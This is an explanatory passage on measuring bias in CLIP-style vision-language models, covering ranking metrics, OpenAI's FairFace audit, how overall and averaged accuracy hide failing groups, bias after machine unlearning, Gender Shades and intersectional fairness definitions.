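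Skew also depends on k, and it ignores the order within the top k. Geyik and colleagues' remedy is the normalized discounted cumulative KL-divergence, or NDKL. At each position i in the ranking, the tester takes the group shares among the first i results and measures how far they are from the desired shares:

KL at position i = sum over groups of (share in first i) × ln (share in first i / desired share)

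NDKL is the weighted average of these values over the whole ranking, with weight 1 / log₂(i + 1) for position i, so the top of the list counts most. For a ranking of two men followed by two women, with equal desired shares, the four KL values are 0.69, 0.69, 0.06 and 0, and NDKL is 0.45. MaxSkew@4 is zero because each group has its desired share of the full list. Two women followed by two men would also score 0.45, since NDKL doesn't show which group is ahead. An alternating list still scores 0.28, because the first result can't be split equally between the groups, though this matters less in long rankings.

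*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022) applied these metrics to CLIP by searching face collections for phrases such as "a photo of a smart person" and averaging the scores over the queries. Berg and colleagues took pairs of opposite adjectives from a psychological test of unconscious associations, but left out pairs such as "happy" and "sad", which a facial expression might justify. For gender on FairFace, four sizes of OpenAI's CLIP had a MaxSkew@1000 between 0.185 and 0.233. If the desired shares are equal, about 60% to 63% of the top 1,000 faces for a single query with a score in that range would be of one gender.

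Berg and colleagues ask for balanced results only on queries they consider neutral. A search for a 19th-century dockworker, for example, should return mostly men. They accept that deciding which queries are neutral is a value judgment.

### OpenAI's 2021 audit on FairFace

OpenAI's audit of CLIP on FairFace is the best-known example of how much the label set can change a fairness result. The table gives its results for each group as percentages. The accuracy columns are for classifying faces as male or female, and the last two columns are for the label set containing insults.

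| FairFace category | Gender accuracy, men | Gender accuracy, women | Given a crime-related label | Given a non-human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 96.3 | 97.1 | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| White | 96.4 | 95.3 | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 97.7 | 98.3 | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Latino | 97.2 | 97.8 | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 98.3 | 97.5 | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 95.5 | 97.2 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 96.8 | 96.4 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

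Zero-shot CLIP classified gender correctly for 95.3% to 98.3% of the faces in each of the 14 combinations of race and gender. The accuracy gap is 3 percentage points and worst-group accuracy is 95.3%, so the model looks nearly fair on these metrics alone.

For the other test, Agarwal and colleagues gave 21 labels to the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP. Fourteen paired each race category with each gender, three were crime-related ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). The model put 4.9% of all images in a non-human category, with a confidence interval of 4.6% to 5.4%. For images of Black people the interval was 12.6% to 16.4%, well above the next-highest group's rate of 7.6%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

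Crime-related labels had an even larger gap, from 1.3% of East Asian faces to 24.9% of White faces, but the order of the groups was different. CLIP gave a crime-related or non-human label to 30.8% of Black faces, 30.4% of White faces and 32.0% of Indian faces. Reporting only these nearly equal totals would have hidden the worst result, which is that CLIP gave non-human labels, with their history as racist abuse, to Black faces almost three times as often as to White faces.

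### How one model passes one test and fails the other

Both tests use the same image vectors but different text vectors, so the comparisons that decide the label also differ. In the gender test, CLIP chooses between "male" and "female", so the only possible error on a photograph of a man is to label him "female". In the larger test, an image can be much closer to "man" than to "woman" and still be slightly closer to "thief" than to either. Gender accuracy doesn't measure the margin between "thief" and the gender labels.

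The correct labels in the larger set were also hard for the model to match, because each combined a gender with a race. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP chose the right race for only 58.3% of White faces. A small classifier trained on the same image vectors was right for 93.4%, so the vectors contained the information but the prompts failed to use it. When the correct label matches an image weakly, a label that should never be chosen can win with only a modest similarity. This may partly explain why White faces received so many crime-related labels, though the audit did not test it.

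Age is a clearer case. People under 20 received harmful labels most often, and none of the 21 labels fitted a child well. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added one label, "child", and ran the test again. The table gives the percentage of images in each age band that received any crime-related or non-human label.

| Age | 21 labels | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0 | 4.3 |
| 10–19 | 29.5 | 14.7 |
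| 20–29 | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| 30–39 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| 40–49 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| 50–59 | 19.1 | 18.6 |
| 60–69 | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Over 70 | 10.4 | 9.4 |

For ages 3 to 9, adding the label "child" cut the share by almost nine-tenths without changing the model. A child's face was exactly as similar to the word "thief" as before, but "child" was now available as a closer match. The share barely changed for adults, since "child" rarely fits them. A developer can therefore create a disparity by leaving out a suitable label for some group, and a tester can remove it from the score by adding one, even though the association remains in the model.

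Someone might build a product with such labels. Radford and colleagues mention a store that tries to classify shoplifters, and the test shows what the model would do for such a user. It doesn't estimate how often people encounter these labels in practice, and the percentages describe a 2021 model, so they aren't evidence about current models.

### Thresholds, wording and images

When a system tags images, the results also depend on the probability a label must reach to be assigned. Agarwal and colleagues tried two cut-offs on their photographs of members of Congress, using a list of 300 occupations. At 4%, the top labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A 4% cut-off is high for 300 labels, where the average probability is 0.33%, but it would be below average for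 ten labels. Hall and colleagues point out that CLIP's scores have no meaningful scale of their own, so there is no natural cut-off.

Prompt wording affects some metrics much more than others. Berg and colleagues tried the Word Embedding Association Test, which was inspired by psychologists' work on unconscious bias. It measures how much more similar, on average, images of men are than images of women to one set of words, then subtracts the same quantity for an opposed set. On both FairFace and UTKFace, another face dataset, small changes to the sentence around the words turned the score from positive to negative, reversing the direction of the supposed bias. They suggest this happened because the test was designed for single words, not whole sentences.

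MaxSkew@1000 and NDKL were steadier across the same kinds of change. Rankings have one advantage over a pair of opposed prompts: adding the same amount to every image's similarity does not change the order. A new wording can still change the ranking if it raises some images' similarity more than others', so this is a reason to prefer rankings but does not guarantee that they will be stable.

Many testers average over several wordings. *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023) averages the text vectors of several prompts for the same subject and then runs one search, while Berg and colleagues run a search for each wording and average the scores. Both methods reduce the influence of any one wording, but only the second lets the tester report how much the score varies between wordings. Prompts also affect ordinary accuracy. Ali and colleagues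 used one prompt and measured 63.8% on ImageNet for CLIP ViT-B/16, while Berg and colleagues report 68.1% for the same model. Ali and colleagues note that OpenAI combined several prompts, which can account for differences of this size.

Generative vision-language models take instructions instead of label prompts, and rewording these also affects fairness results, though usually not much. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tested three tasks, such as asking whether a person in a photograph had wavy hair, each with an original instruction and two paraphrases. Fairness results were broadly consistent across the wordings, with a few large exceptions, such as Qwen2.5-VL on the celebrity photographs of the CelebA dataset. The tasks already had relatively large disparities, so the test is better evidence that rewording doesn't remove a gap than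 that it can't create one.

The choice of images can change the metrics as much as the choice of prompts. Ramos and colleagues measured how evenly 29 CLIP models matched pictures of different groups to the right caption, both on a whole collection and on clusters of similar pictures. The model with the fourth-smallest gender bias overall had the largest on pictures containing guitars. The correlation between the models' gender-bias ranking on a cluster and their overall ranking was 0.59 for watermarked pictures, where 1 would mean the same order, but −0.01 for sports and −0.12 for guitars. A model chosen as the least biased on one image set may therefore not be among the least biased on another.

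Using existing captions to sort images into groups adds errors. Hall and colleagues studied CLIP on two collections of everyday scenes and found that annotators often used "mother" and "child" for pairs of animals. They also warn that an annotator may write "female doctor" for a woman but only "doctor" for a man, so a search for gendered words finds some doctors and misses others. The way images were grouped changed the size of the measured gaps and sometimes which group scored higher. Average precision, a common ranking score, also caused reversals. It depends on the base rate, so a group with a larger share of true examples of a label can score higher even if the model ranks both groups' images equally well.

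### What a report must state

A fairness figure for a CLIP-style model is reproducible only if someone else could rebuild both the classifier and the calculation. That requires:

- the exact model version, since "CLIP" covers many sizes and training sets;
- the images, including any that the tester removed, and how the tester assigned people to groups;
- the full label set or list of queries, word for word, with the sentence templates and the way the tester combined them;
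- the rule for assigning a label, whether the highest score or a cut-off, and the value of the cut-off;
- the formula, including how the tester averaged over labels, queries and groups, and whether the gaps were signed;
- for image search, the value of k and the desired shares;
- the selection rate or accuracy of each group, so that readers can compute a different summary;
- the spread of the score across wordings and across samples of images.

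Small omissions in the reported settings can affect the scores. *DeAR* (2023), which proposes a way to reduce bias, used inconsistent settings to compute skew for different models, and its baselines changed when the settings were made consistent. It states its settings in unusual detail: k = 1,000 for FairFace, k = 100 for a smaller collection, and a minimum cosine similarity of 0.1 for an image to count as a match. Jung and colleagues report a Skew@100 for unmodified XVLM of 0.2355 in their main comparison and 0.4463 in a test of design choices. The first figure is a mean over ten subsets of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.1425. Their method lowered it to 0.2032, an improvement much smaller than the variation between subsets.

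Agarwal and colleagues meet part of this standard. They name the model version, describe the 21 labels and give the result for each group, but they do not give the sentence in which they placed each label. Adding "child" changed the results, so the choice of sentence may also have affected the 14.4% figure.

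## How can overall accuracy hide a group on which the model fails?

### Overall accuracy is a weighted average

Suppose a test set has N images, and group g supplies n_g of them, of which the model labels c_g correctly. Then

overall accuracy = (sum over groups of c_g) / N = sum over groups of (n_g / N) × (c_g / n_g)

The factor n_g / N is the group's share of the test images, and c_g / n_g is its per-group accuracy. Overall accuracy is therefore the average of the per-group accuracies, weighted by group size.

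If accuracy falls by d in a group that makes up a share p of the images, and accuracy on the other images stays the same, overall accuracy falls by p × d. For example, if accuracy falls by 40 percentage points in a group that makes up 5% of the images, overall accuracy falls by only 2 points. A rise of about 2.1 points in accuracy on the other 95% would cancel that drop.

The same arithmetic gives the worst result that a published overall accuracy, A, leaves possible for a group. All the errors might be in that group, so

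lowest possible accuracy of a group with share p = 1 − (1 − A) / p

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With an overall accuracy of 95%, a group with a fifth of the images could have an accuracy of 75%, and a group with a tenth could have 50%. A group with a twentieth or less could be wrong every time.

### Blond men in CelebA

A standard test uses CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity portraits, and asks a model whether the person has blond hair. *ExMap* (2024) lists the number of test images in each group: 9,767 women and 7,535 men who aren't blond, 2,480 blond women, and 180 blond men. Blond men are only 0.9% of the 19,962 images, so a model could get every one of them wrong and still have an overall accuracy of 99.1%.

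In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP for this task with a common method that takes little compute: they left the image encoder unchanged and trained a small classifier on its image vectors. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, average accuracy rose from 88.0% for zero-shot classification to 94.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 55.0% to 11.9%.

The results table doesn't name the group with 11.9% accuracy after training, but it must be the blond men. At 94.7% overall accuracy, the model made about 1,060 errors. At 11.9% accuracy, blond women alone would account for about 2,180 errors, and either of the two larger groups would account for many more. Before training, the lowest accuracy of any group was 55.0%, so the blond men lost at least 43 points. That drop took about 0.4 points off overall accuracy, which still rose by 6.7 points.

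The likely reason is that women make up over 94% of the blond people in the training images, so a classifier makes fewer mistakes in training if it treats a male face as evidence against blond hair. A training method that Zhu and colleagues designed for such cases reached 91.1% accuracy on the worst group and 92.1% on average with the same encoder, which shows that the image vectors did contain the information the classifier needed.

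Developers who choose between versions of a model by overall accuracy can also pick one that does poorly on some group. *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark study that trained over 10,000 models on images, text and medical records, compared several selection rules on six datasets. Picking the version with the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that was on average 15.0 points below the best available, and 18.6 points below on CelebA. Picking the version with the highest accuracy on its worst *class* gave a worst-group accuracy only 1.8 points below the best on average, and that rule needs no information about groups.

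Compressing a model can have a similar effect, though the evidence is more mixed. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary image classifier (not a CLIP-style model) on the blond hair task and removed 95% of its weights. Overall accuracy fell only from 94.73% to 93.39%. The false positive rate, here the share of non-blond people the model called blond, rose by 49.5% for men, but only from 0.93% to about 1.4%, and by 6.3% for women, from 4.1% to 4.4%. Hooker and colleagues concluded that compression amplifies bias. However, the share of blond people the model missed grew more for women, from 19.1% to 26.8%, than for men, from 62.7% to 67.9%. Compression added errors unevenly, but which gender it hurt more depends on the type of error.

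*You Never Know* (Slyman, Kanneganti and colleagues, 2024) tested quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and found no consistent change in bias across eight CLIP models and three quantization methods. The paper tested whether the average change across models differs from zero, so a model whose gaps between groups widened can cancel out one whose gaps narrowed. It didn't test pruning, the removal of weights. Two direct comparisons on language models found pruning riskier than quantization, according to the review in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026). A developer who compresses a model would have to measure its performance on each group again.

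### The plain average has its own blind spot

An obvious remedy is to give each group the same weight, whatever its size:

plain average = (sum of per-group accuracies) / number of groups

A macro average counts every group equally, while a micro average weights groups by size. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 100 cases in three classes. A model classifies 80 correctly, so the micro average is 80.0%. It finds only half of the cases in one class, which lowers the macro average to 74.4%.

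The plain average of the per-group accuracies is the accuracy the model would have on a test set with equal numbers from each group. *Change is Hard* therefore calls it "adjusted accuracy". Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on how many photographs of each group a tester collected.

The plain average of per-group accuracies can still hide a group on which the model fails. With K groups, a drop of d in one group's accuracy lowers the average by d / K. FairFace has 14 combinations of race and gender, so a 30-point drop in one combination lowers the average by 2.1 points, and a 2.3-point gain in each of the others cancels it. If the group makes up more than 1/K of the test set, its drop lowers the plain average less than it lowers overall accuracy.

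Worst-group accuracy doesn't hide a group on which the model fails, but it describes only that one group. *CIFA* (2026), an audit method for face analysis, reports it along with the standard deviation of the group accuracies and how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy. None of these numbers alone can replace the list of per-group accuracies.

### What happens when CLIP "forgets" young women

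Both averages are misleading on the same data in an experiment from April 2026. *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (Haruna, Dauda and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to other groups when a model forgets one. Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training data from a model, and privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR have driven interest in it.

They used CLIP to sort the CelebA test images with four prompts: "a photo of a young woman", "a young man", "an old woman" and "an old man". The images show 10,331 young women, 4,783 young men, 1,916 old women and 2,932 old men, according to CelebA's tags. They then made the classifier forget young women, the largest group, in three ways, none of which involves retraining CLIP:

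- Prompt erasure replaces the text vector for "young woman" with zeros. Every image then has a similarity of zero to that label. CLIP's similarities to real prompts are nearly always positive, so the label never wins.
- Prompt reweighting also deletes the "young woman" vector, but first adds part of it to the vectors of the other three labels. The labels most similar to "young woman" receive the most.
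- The refusal vector method changes the image vectors. It finds the direction that leads from the average image of the other groups to the average image of a young woman, and removes that component from every image vector and every label vector.

The published results give the accuracy for young women, the unweighted average for the other three groups, the change in each group, and the gap between the best and worst groups. For CLIP ViT-B/32, these are enough to calculate every group's accuracy. Before any forgetting, accuracy was 98.76% for young women and the gap was 72.98 points, so accuracy for the worst group was 25.78%. After prompt erasure, the best group had 96.97%, which is exactly 25.78 plus the gain for old women, so old women were the worst group before forgetting. The other two groups' accuracies before forgetting must add up to 137.84, and only 92.44% for young men and 45.40%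 for old men also reproduce the gap reported for the refusal vector.

The table gives the accuracies calculated this way, as percentages. The last two columns are averages over all four groups.

| Method | Young women | Young men | Old women | Old men | Overall | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 98.76 | 92.44 | 25.78 | 45.40 | 82.4 | 65.6 |
| Prompt erasure | 0.00 | 93.32 | 96.97 | 45.43 | 38.3 | 58.9 |
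| Prompt reweighting | 0.00 | 78.33 | 95.77 | 74.15 | 38.9 | 62.1 |
| Refusal vector | 64.30 | 62.58 | 25.88 | 10.95 | 52.4 | 40.9 |

In the first row, the model has an overall accuracy of 82.4% but is right only about a quarter of the time for the 1,916 old women. Old women are 9.6% of the images, so labelling them as accurately as young women would have raised overall accuracy by only 7 points. The other two sizes of CLIP also did poorly on old women, with accuracies of 36.5% and 30.3%.

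In the third row, the plain average hides a loss. Haruna and colleagues measure how much of the model's usefulness each method preserves by averaging accuracy over the three groups it was supposed to keep. Prompt reweighting raised this average from 54.54% to 82.75%, the best result of the three methods, but accuracy on young men fell by 14.11 points. Weighting the three groups by size also hides the loss, since that average rises from 64.9% to 80.5%. Reweighting most likely made the model choose "old man" over "young man" more often, which would help old men at the expense of young men. Haruna and colleagues recommend always reporting per-group accuracy, and their table supports this.

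### Did forgetting make the model less fair?

Haruna and colleagues conclude that forgetting moves bias to other groups instead of removing it, partly because their "demographic parity gap" rises from 0.73 to 0.97 after prompt erasure. However, their formula measures a difference in per-group accuracy, since it compares the share of young women labelled "young woman" with the share of old women labelled "old woman", and so on. A demographic parity gap compares how often different groups receive the *same* label. *FairLens* (2026), a test of generative vision-language models, does this by counting how often each group's faces lead to an unfavorable answer, such as "Suspect" in a legal question. Parity wouldn't be a sensible goal for the four labels in the CelebA experiment, because they name the groups themselves, as "woman" does in the test on members of Congress.

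The reported gap also had to be large after prompt erasure and prompt reweighting. Both methods reduced accuracy for young women to zero, as intended, so the gap between the best and worst groups equals the best group's accuracy, and the score worsens as that accuracy rises. Among the three groups that the model was meant to keep, the gap shrank from 66.7 points to 51.5 with prompt erasure and 21.6 with prompt reweighting.

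Only the refusal vector narrowed the reported gap, from 73.0 to 53.4 points. It did so by levelling down, making the model much worse for young women, young men and old men while old women gained 0.1 points.

Haruna and colleagues also describe the jump in accuracy for old women as a transfer from young women, but prompt erasure allows a simpler explanation. Deleting a label can only change the result for images that had received that label. Old women gained 71.19 points, so at least 71% of them must have been labelled "young woman" before, with "old woman" as the next-closest label. CLIP could already tell that they were women, but it called them young. Old men gained almost nothing, because "young woman" was hardly ever the label that outscored "old man". The effect is the reverse of the one in OpenAI's audit, where adding the label "child" reduced the harmful labels given to children.

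This also explains why the change followed gender and not age. After erasure, "old woman" is the only female label left. Haruna and colleagues found that the average image vectors of young and old women are closer together (a cosine similarity of 0.945) than those of young women and young men (0.885). The classifier still has to label photographs of young women, and it will label most of them "old woman".

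So the accuracy for old women became very high while the label itself became nearly useless. To see this, one needs the label's precision:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

After prompt erasure, the model correctly labelled 1,858 old women. Haruna and colleagues don't report how many young women it also labelled "old woman". If it gave that label to nine in ten of them, about 9,300 people, the label's precision was 17%. Even if it gave the label to only half, precision was 26%. Before erasure, the model labelled all but 128 young women correctly, so at most 128 can have received the label "old woman". If it rarely gave that label to men, precision was about 79% or more.

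Precision depends on the mix of people in the test set, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) explains, and CelebA has over five times as many young women as old women. If the numbers were equal, precision after erasure would be about 50%, still no better than guessing between the two groups. *Change is Hard* found more generally that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class.

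### A score that counts gains as harm

To summarize the side effects of forgetting, Haruna and colleagues introduce a redistribution score. It is the average size of the change in accuracy across the groups that the model was meant to keep, ignoring whether the change was up or down:

redistribution score = (sum over kept groups of |accuracy after − accuracy before|) / number of kept groups

They treat a higher score as more severe redistribution of bias. The table splits the ViT-B/32 score into its two parts, in percentage points. Each part is an average over the three groups.

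| Method | Redistribution score | Part from gains | Part from losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt erasure | 24.03 | 24.03 | 0.00 |
| Prompt reweighting | 37.62 | 32.91 | 4.70 |
| Refusal vector | 21.47 | 0.03 | 21.44 |

The refusal vector has the best score, although nearly all of its changes were losses, while prompt erasure didn't lower the accuracy of any kept group. The score is a reasonable measure of how much else changed, since someone who asks for one group to be forgotten may not want any other results to change, but it can't rank the methods by how much they harmed the other groups. Separate figures for gains and losses would be better for that, together with precision, since the gains here came with thousands of new mislabelled images.

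In *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measure side effects differently. They divide accuracy after forgetting by accuracy before, and cap the result at 100% so that gains earn no extra credit. Their experiments, on animals and objects, also show that forgetting can lower accuracy on a related group, whereas it raised accuracy on old women. They retrained CLIP to forget marmosets but keep three other kinds of monkey, all labeled "monkey". With simple training that increases the error on marmosets, accuracy on the other monkeys fell from 54.7% to 0.9%. The other monkeys shared the label that CLIP was unlearning, whereas old women had their own label and forgetting weakened a competing one.

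It is unclear how far the results of Haruna and colleagues apply elsewhere. They used one dataset and had the model forget one group, the largest and best-served. As they note, forgetting a minority might have quite different effects, and so might methods that retrain the model. Prompt erasure and prompt reweighting don't change CLIP itself, so anyone who typed "a photo of a young woman" into the original model would get the old results.

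The labels are also rough, because CelebA records age only as a yes-or-no tag for "Young". The "old" group therefore includes everyone without that tag, and "a photo of an old woman" may be a poor description of a 45-year-old. Part of the 25.78% may come from that mismatch. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds that CelebA's tags are known to be inconsistent and partly wrong.

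### Hidden stratification

Per-group accuracy is also an average, so it can hide a failure on a smaller group within the group. Before compression, the classifier that Hooker and colleagues trained was wrong about 2.4% of the men in CelebA and 7.2% of the women, so a report by gender would show it working better for men. But it failed to identify 62.7% of blond men as blond, compared with 19.1% of blond women. Blond men are only 2.3% of the men in the test set, so these errors add just 1.5 points to the men's error rate.

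Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It means that the data contains unlabelled subsets on which a model may do much worse than its average. Their clearest example is a model that looked for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. They measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive image above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.87 on all cases, 0.94 on those with a visible chest drain, and 0.77 on those without one. A drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worst on untreated patients, who were in most danger. Drains were present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, which made the overall result look reassuring.

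The subset can also be rare for reasons other than a spurious correlation. A model that detected hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of those in the cervical part of the hip. Cervical fractures were 13% of the cases but about 7 of the 12 that the model missed.

Testers can't compute a score for a group they haven't thought of, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding such groups. An expert can list and label the important subsets in advance, but this takes time and misses any subset the expert leaves out. A reviewer can look for patterns in the model's mistakes, which is how the researchers noticed the chest drains. Software can also cluster the images by the model's internal vectors and compare the clusters' error rates. For pneumothorax, clustering produced a high-error cluster in which 17% of the images had drains and a low-error cluster in which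 84% did. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, it barely separated the subsets.

Hooker and colleagues suggest another method that needs no group labels. They compare many compressed and uncompressed models and pick out the images on which the two sets disagree. These images contain rare combinations of features more often than the dataset as a whole does, so a person can review a few thousand images instead of the full dataset.

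*Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that methods for improving worst-group accuracy usually assume the groups are already known, but that the records needed to define them are often incomplete or missing. For photographs of people, groups defined by two recorded attributes, such as blond men or old women, are a natural place to start looking for failures.

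## What do combinations of attributes show that single attributes miss?

The best-known test of two attributes at once, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), predates CLIP. It examined simpler software that labels a photograph of a face "male" or "female". The classifiers tested were those that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered in April and May 2017.

Existing test sets had too few women with darker skin for errors on them to affect overall accuracy much. In IJB-A, a US government face dataset, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were women with darker skin. A classifier could have got every one of those women wrong and still scored 95.6%. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, where women hold a large share of the seats. A dermatologist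 assigned each face one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types I to III counted as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker". Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and cover a wide range of skin tones. They inferred gender from names, titles and appearance, so the labels record perceived gender.

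The table gives the percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

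(The paper defines these error rates as one minus precision, but they add up correctly only as the share of each group's faces that the product got wrong.)

Error rates for darker women were much higher than the separate effects of gender and skin type would predict. Microsoft's product had an error rate of 0% for lighter men, 1.7% for lighter women and 6.0% for darker men. If the two effects simply added up, the rate for darker women would have been 7.7%, but it was 20.8%. The same calculation gives 5.9% for Face++ and 18.8% for IBM, but the actual rates were about 35% for both.

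The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, which could have explained the result. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this on the 437 South African portraits, which had good resolution and consistent lighting and included both lighter and darker faces. On these, the error rates for darker women were 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1%, and every mistake Microsoft's product made was on a darker woman. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin tone may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, so it may not itself be the cause. The figures describe products from 2017 and are out of date, but the study made testing by combined attributes a standard part of auditing face software.

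### What single-attribute scores leave open

Consider a model that has the following accuracies on four groups of equal size.

| | Women | Men | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 75% | 95% | 85% |
| Lighter skin | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Both skin tones | 85% | 85% | 85% |

A report by gender would show 85% accuracy for both women and men, and a report by skin tone would show 85% for both darker and lighter people, so both accuracy gaps would be zero. The same two reports would also fit a model that scores 85% in all four cells, or one that scores 70% on darker women and lighter men and 100% on the other two groups. The score for darker women could be anything from 70% to 100%, and knowing it would determine the other three. With more categories, more scores are needed to work out the rest. FairFace's seven race categories and two genders make 14 cells, and six cell scores would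 be needed in addition to the scores by race and by gender.

The previous section's formula for the worst result that an overall accuracy can hide also applies inside a group. If a group has accuracy M and a subgroup makes up a share q of it, then

lowest possible accuracy of the subgroup = 1 − (1 − M) / q

A model that is correct for 95% of 1,000 women makes 50 mistakes. If 100 of those women are over 70, all 50 mistakes could be on them, and the model's accuracy for women over 70 would then be 50%.

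A subgroup belongs to several reported groups, and a reader who knows the sizes of all of them can sometimes do better than this. In Gender Shades, Microsoft's product misclassified about 61 of the 566 women but only about 5 of the 681 lighter-skinned people. At most 5 of the errors on women were therefore on lighter-skinned women, so at least 56 were on the 271 darker-skinned women, an error rate of about 21%. The published rate is 20.8%. The estimate is this close because the product made almost no errors on lighter-skinned faces. For the table above, the same method gives only a range from 70% to 100%.

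Comparing groups on a single attribute can even reverse the result found within each subgroup. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of university admissions, using numbers adapted from a medical study. Applicants of gender A are admitted more often than those of gender B within each race, at 93.1% against 86.7% in race 1 and 73.0% against 68.8% in race 2. Overall, though, gender A has the lower rate, at 78.0% against 82.6%. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because most gender A applicants belong to race 2, which has the lower admission rate, while most gender B applicants belong to race 1.

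### Subgroup fairness

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named the general problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party. In their example, a population has equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, and a classifier accepts every black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. Men, women, black people and white people all have a selection rate of 50%, so demographic parity holds for race and for gender, even though the rate is 100% for two of the four combinations and 0% for the other two.

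Unfairness to combinations of attributes can arise unintentionally. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), experiments have found that common methods for making classifiers fair often satisfy a fairness constraint for each attribute while substantially violating it for combinations.

Kearns and colleagues' remedy is to set a limit, γ (gamma), and require for every group g in a large collection of groups that

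(share of the population in g) × | overall selection rate − selection rate of g | ≤ γ

In the example, the overall selection rate is 50%. Each combination makes up a quarter of the population and has a selection rate 50 percentage points away from the overall rate. Multiplying the two gives 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the classifier fails for any γ below 0.125. Kearns and colleagues also give a version for errors, which replaces the selection rate with the false positive rate and counts only people whose true label is negative.

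There may be too many groups to check one at a time, since 30 yes-or-no attributes define over a billion combinations. Kearns and colleagues show that finding a violation amounts to a prediction problem. The auditor trains a second model to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. In the example, a model that uses only gender is right half the time, no better than chance. A model that predicts yes for black men and no for everyone else is right 75% of the time, which shows that the classifier treats black men differently. The problem is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods often solve it in practice. Kearns and colleagues used them to train classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across groups defined by 18 protected attributes, in a dataset on crime in American communities.

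A classifier that makes mistakes can't be fair to every subset of people, because it is unfair to the group of people it misclassified. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule can define.

The guarantee also weakens as groups get smaller, because the formula multiplies the gap by the group's share of the population. With γ = 0.01, the selection rate of a group that makes up 20% of the population can differ from the overall rate by at most 5 percentage points. For a group that makes up 2%, the limit is 50 points, and for 1% there is no limit. Kearns and colleagues chose this weighting because a sample can't give a reliable rate for a group with hardly any members. Foulds and colleagues object that it discounts minorities, the people intersectional tests are supposed to protect.

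### Ratios between subgroups

Foulds and colleagues propose a measure that ignores group size. It extends the four-fifths rule to all combinations of attributes and to every outcome, including not receiving the label. A model is ε-differentially fair (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every outcome y and every pair of subgroups i and j,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | subgroup i) / P(Ŷ = y | subgroup j) ≤ e^ε

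The score is the smallest ε for which this holds, the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between two subgroups' rates for the same outcome. Zero means exact parity, and the four-fifths rule corresponds to ln(1/0.8), or 0.223. If a model labels 60% of one subgroup and 50% of another as doctors, the ratio for receiving the label is 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. The ratio for not receiving it is 40% to 50%, or 0.80, which is further from parity, so ε is 0.223. Because ε counts both outcomes, it doesn't depend on which one the tester chooses to compare, as the ordinary ratio does.

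Differential fairness guarantees that someone who learns a person's outcome gains little information about the person's group. Learning the outcome changes the odds that the person belongs to one subgroup rather than another by a factor of at most e^ε.

Checking the smallest combinations also covers all the broader groups. The selection rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for darker and lighter women, so it lies between them. In the admissions example, ε is 0.23 for gender and 0.87 for race, but 1.51 for the combinations. The last figure comes from comparing rejection rates, which were 6 of 87 applicants in one combination and 25 of 80 in another. With subgroup fairness, checking the smallest combinations doesn't cover the broader groups, so the tester has to include those groups in the collection too.

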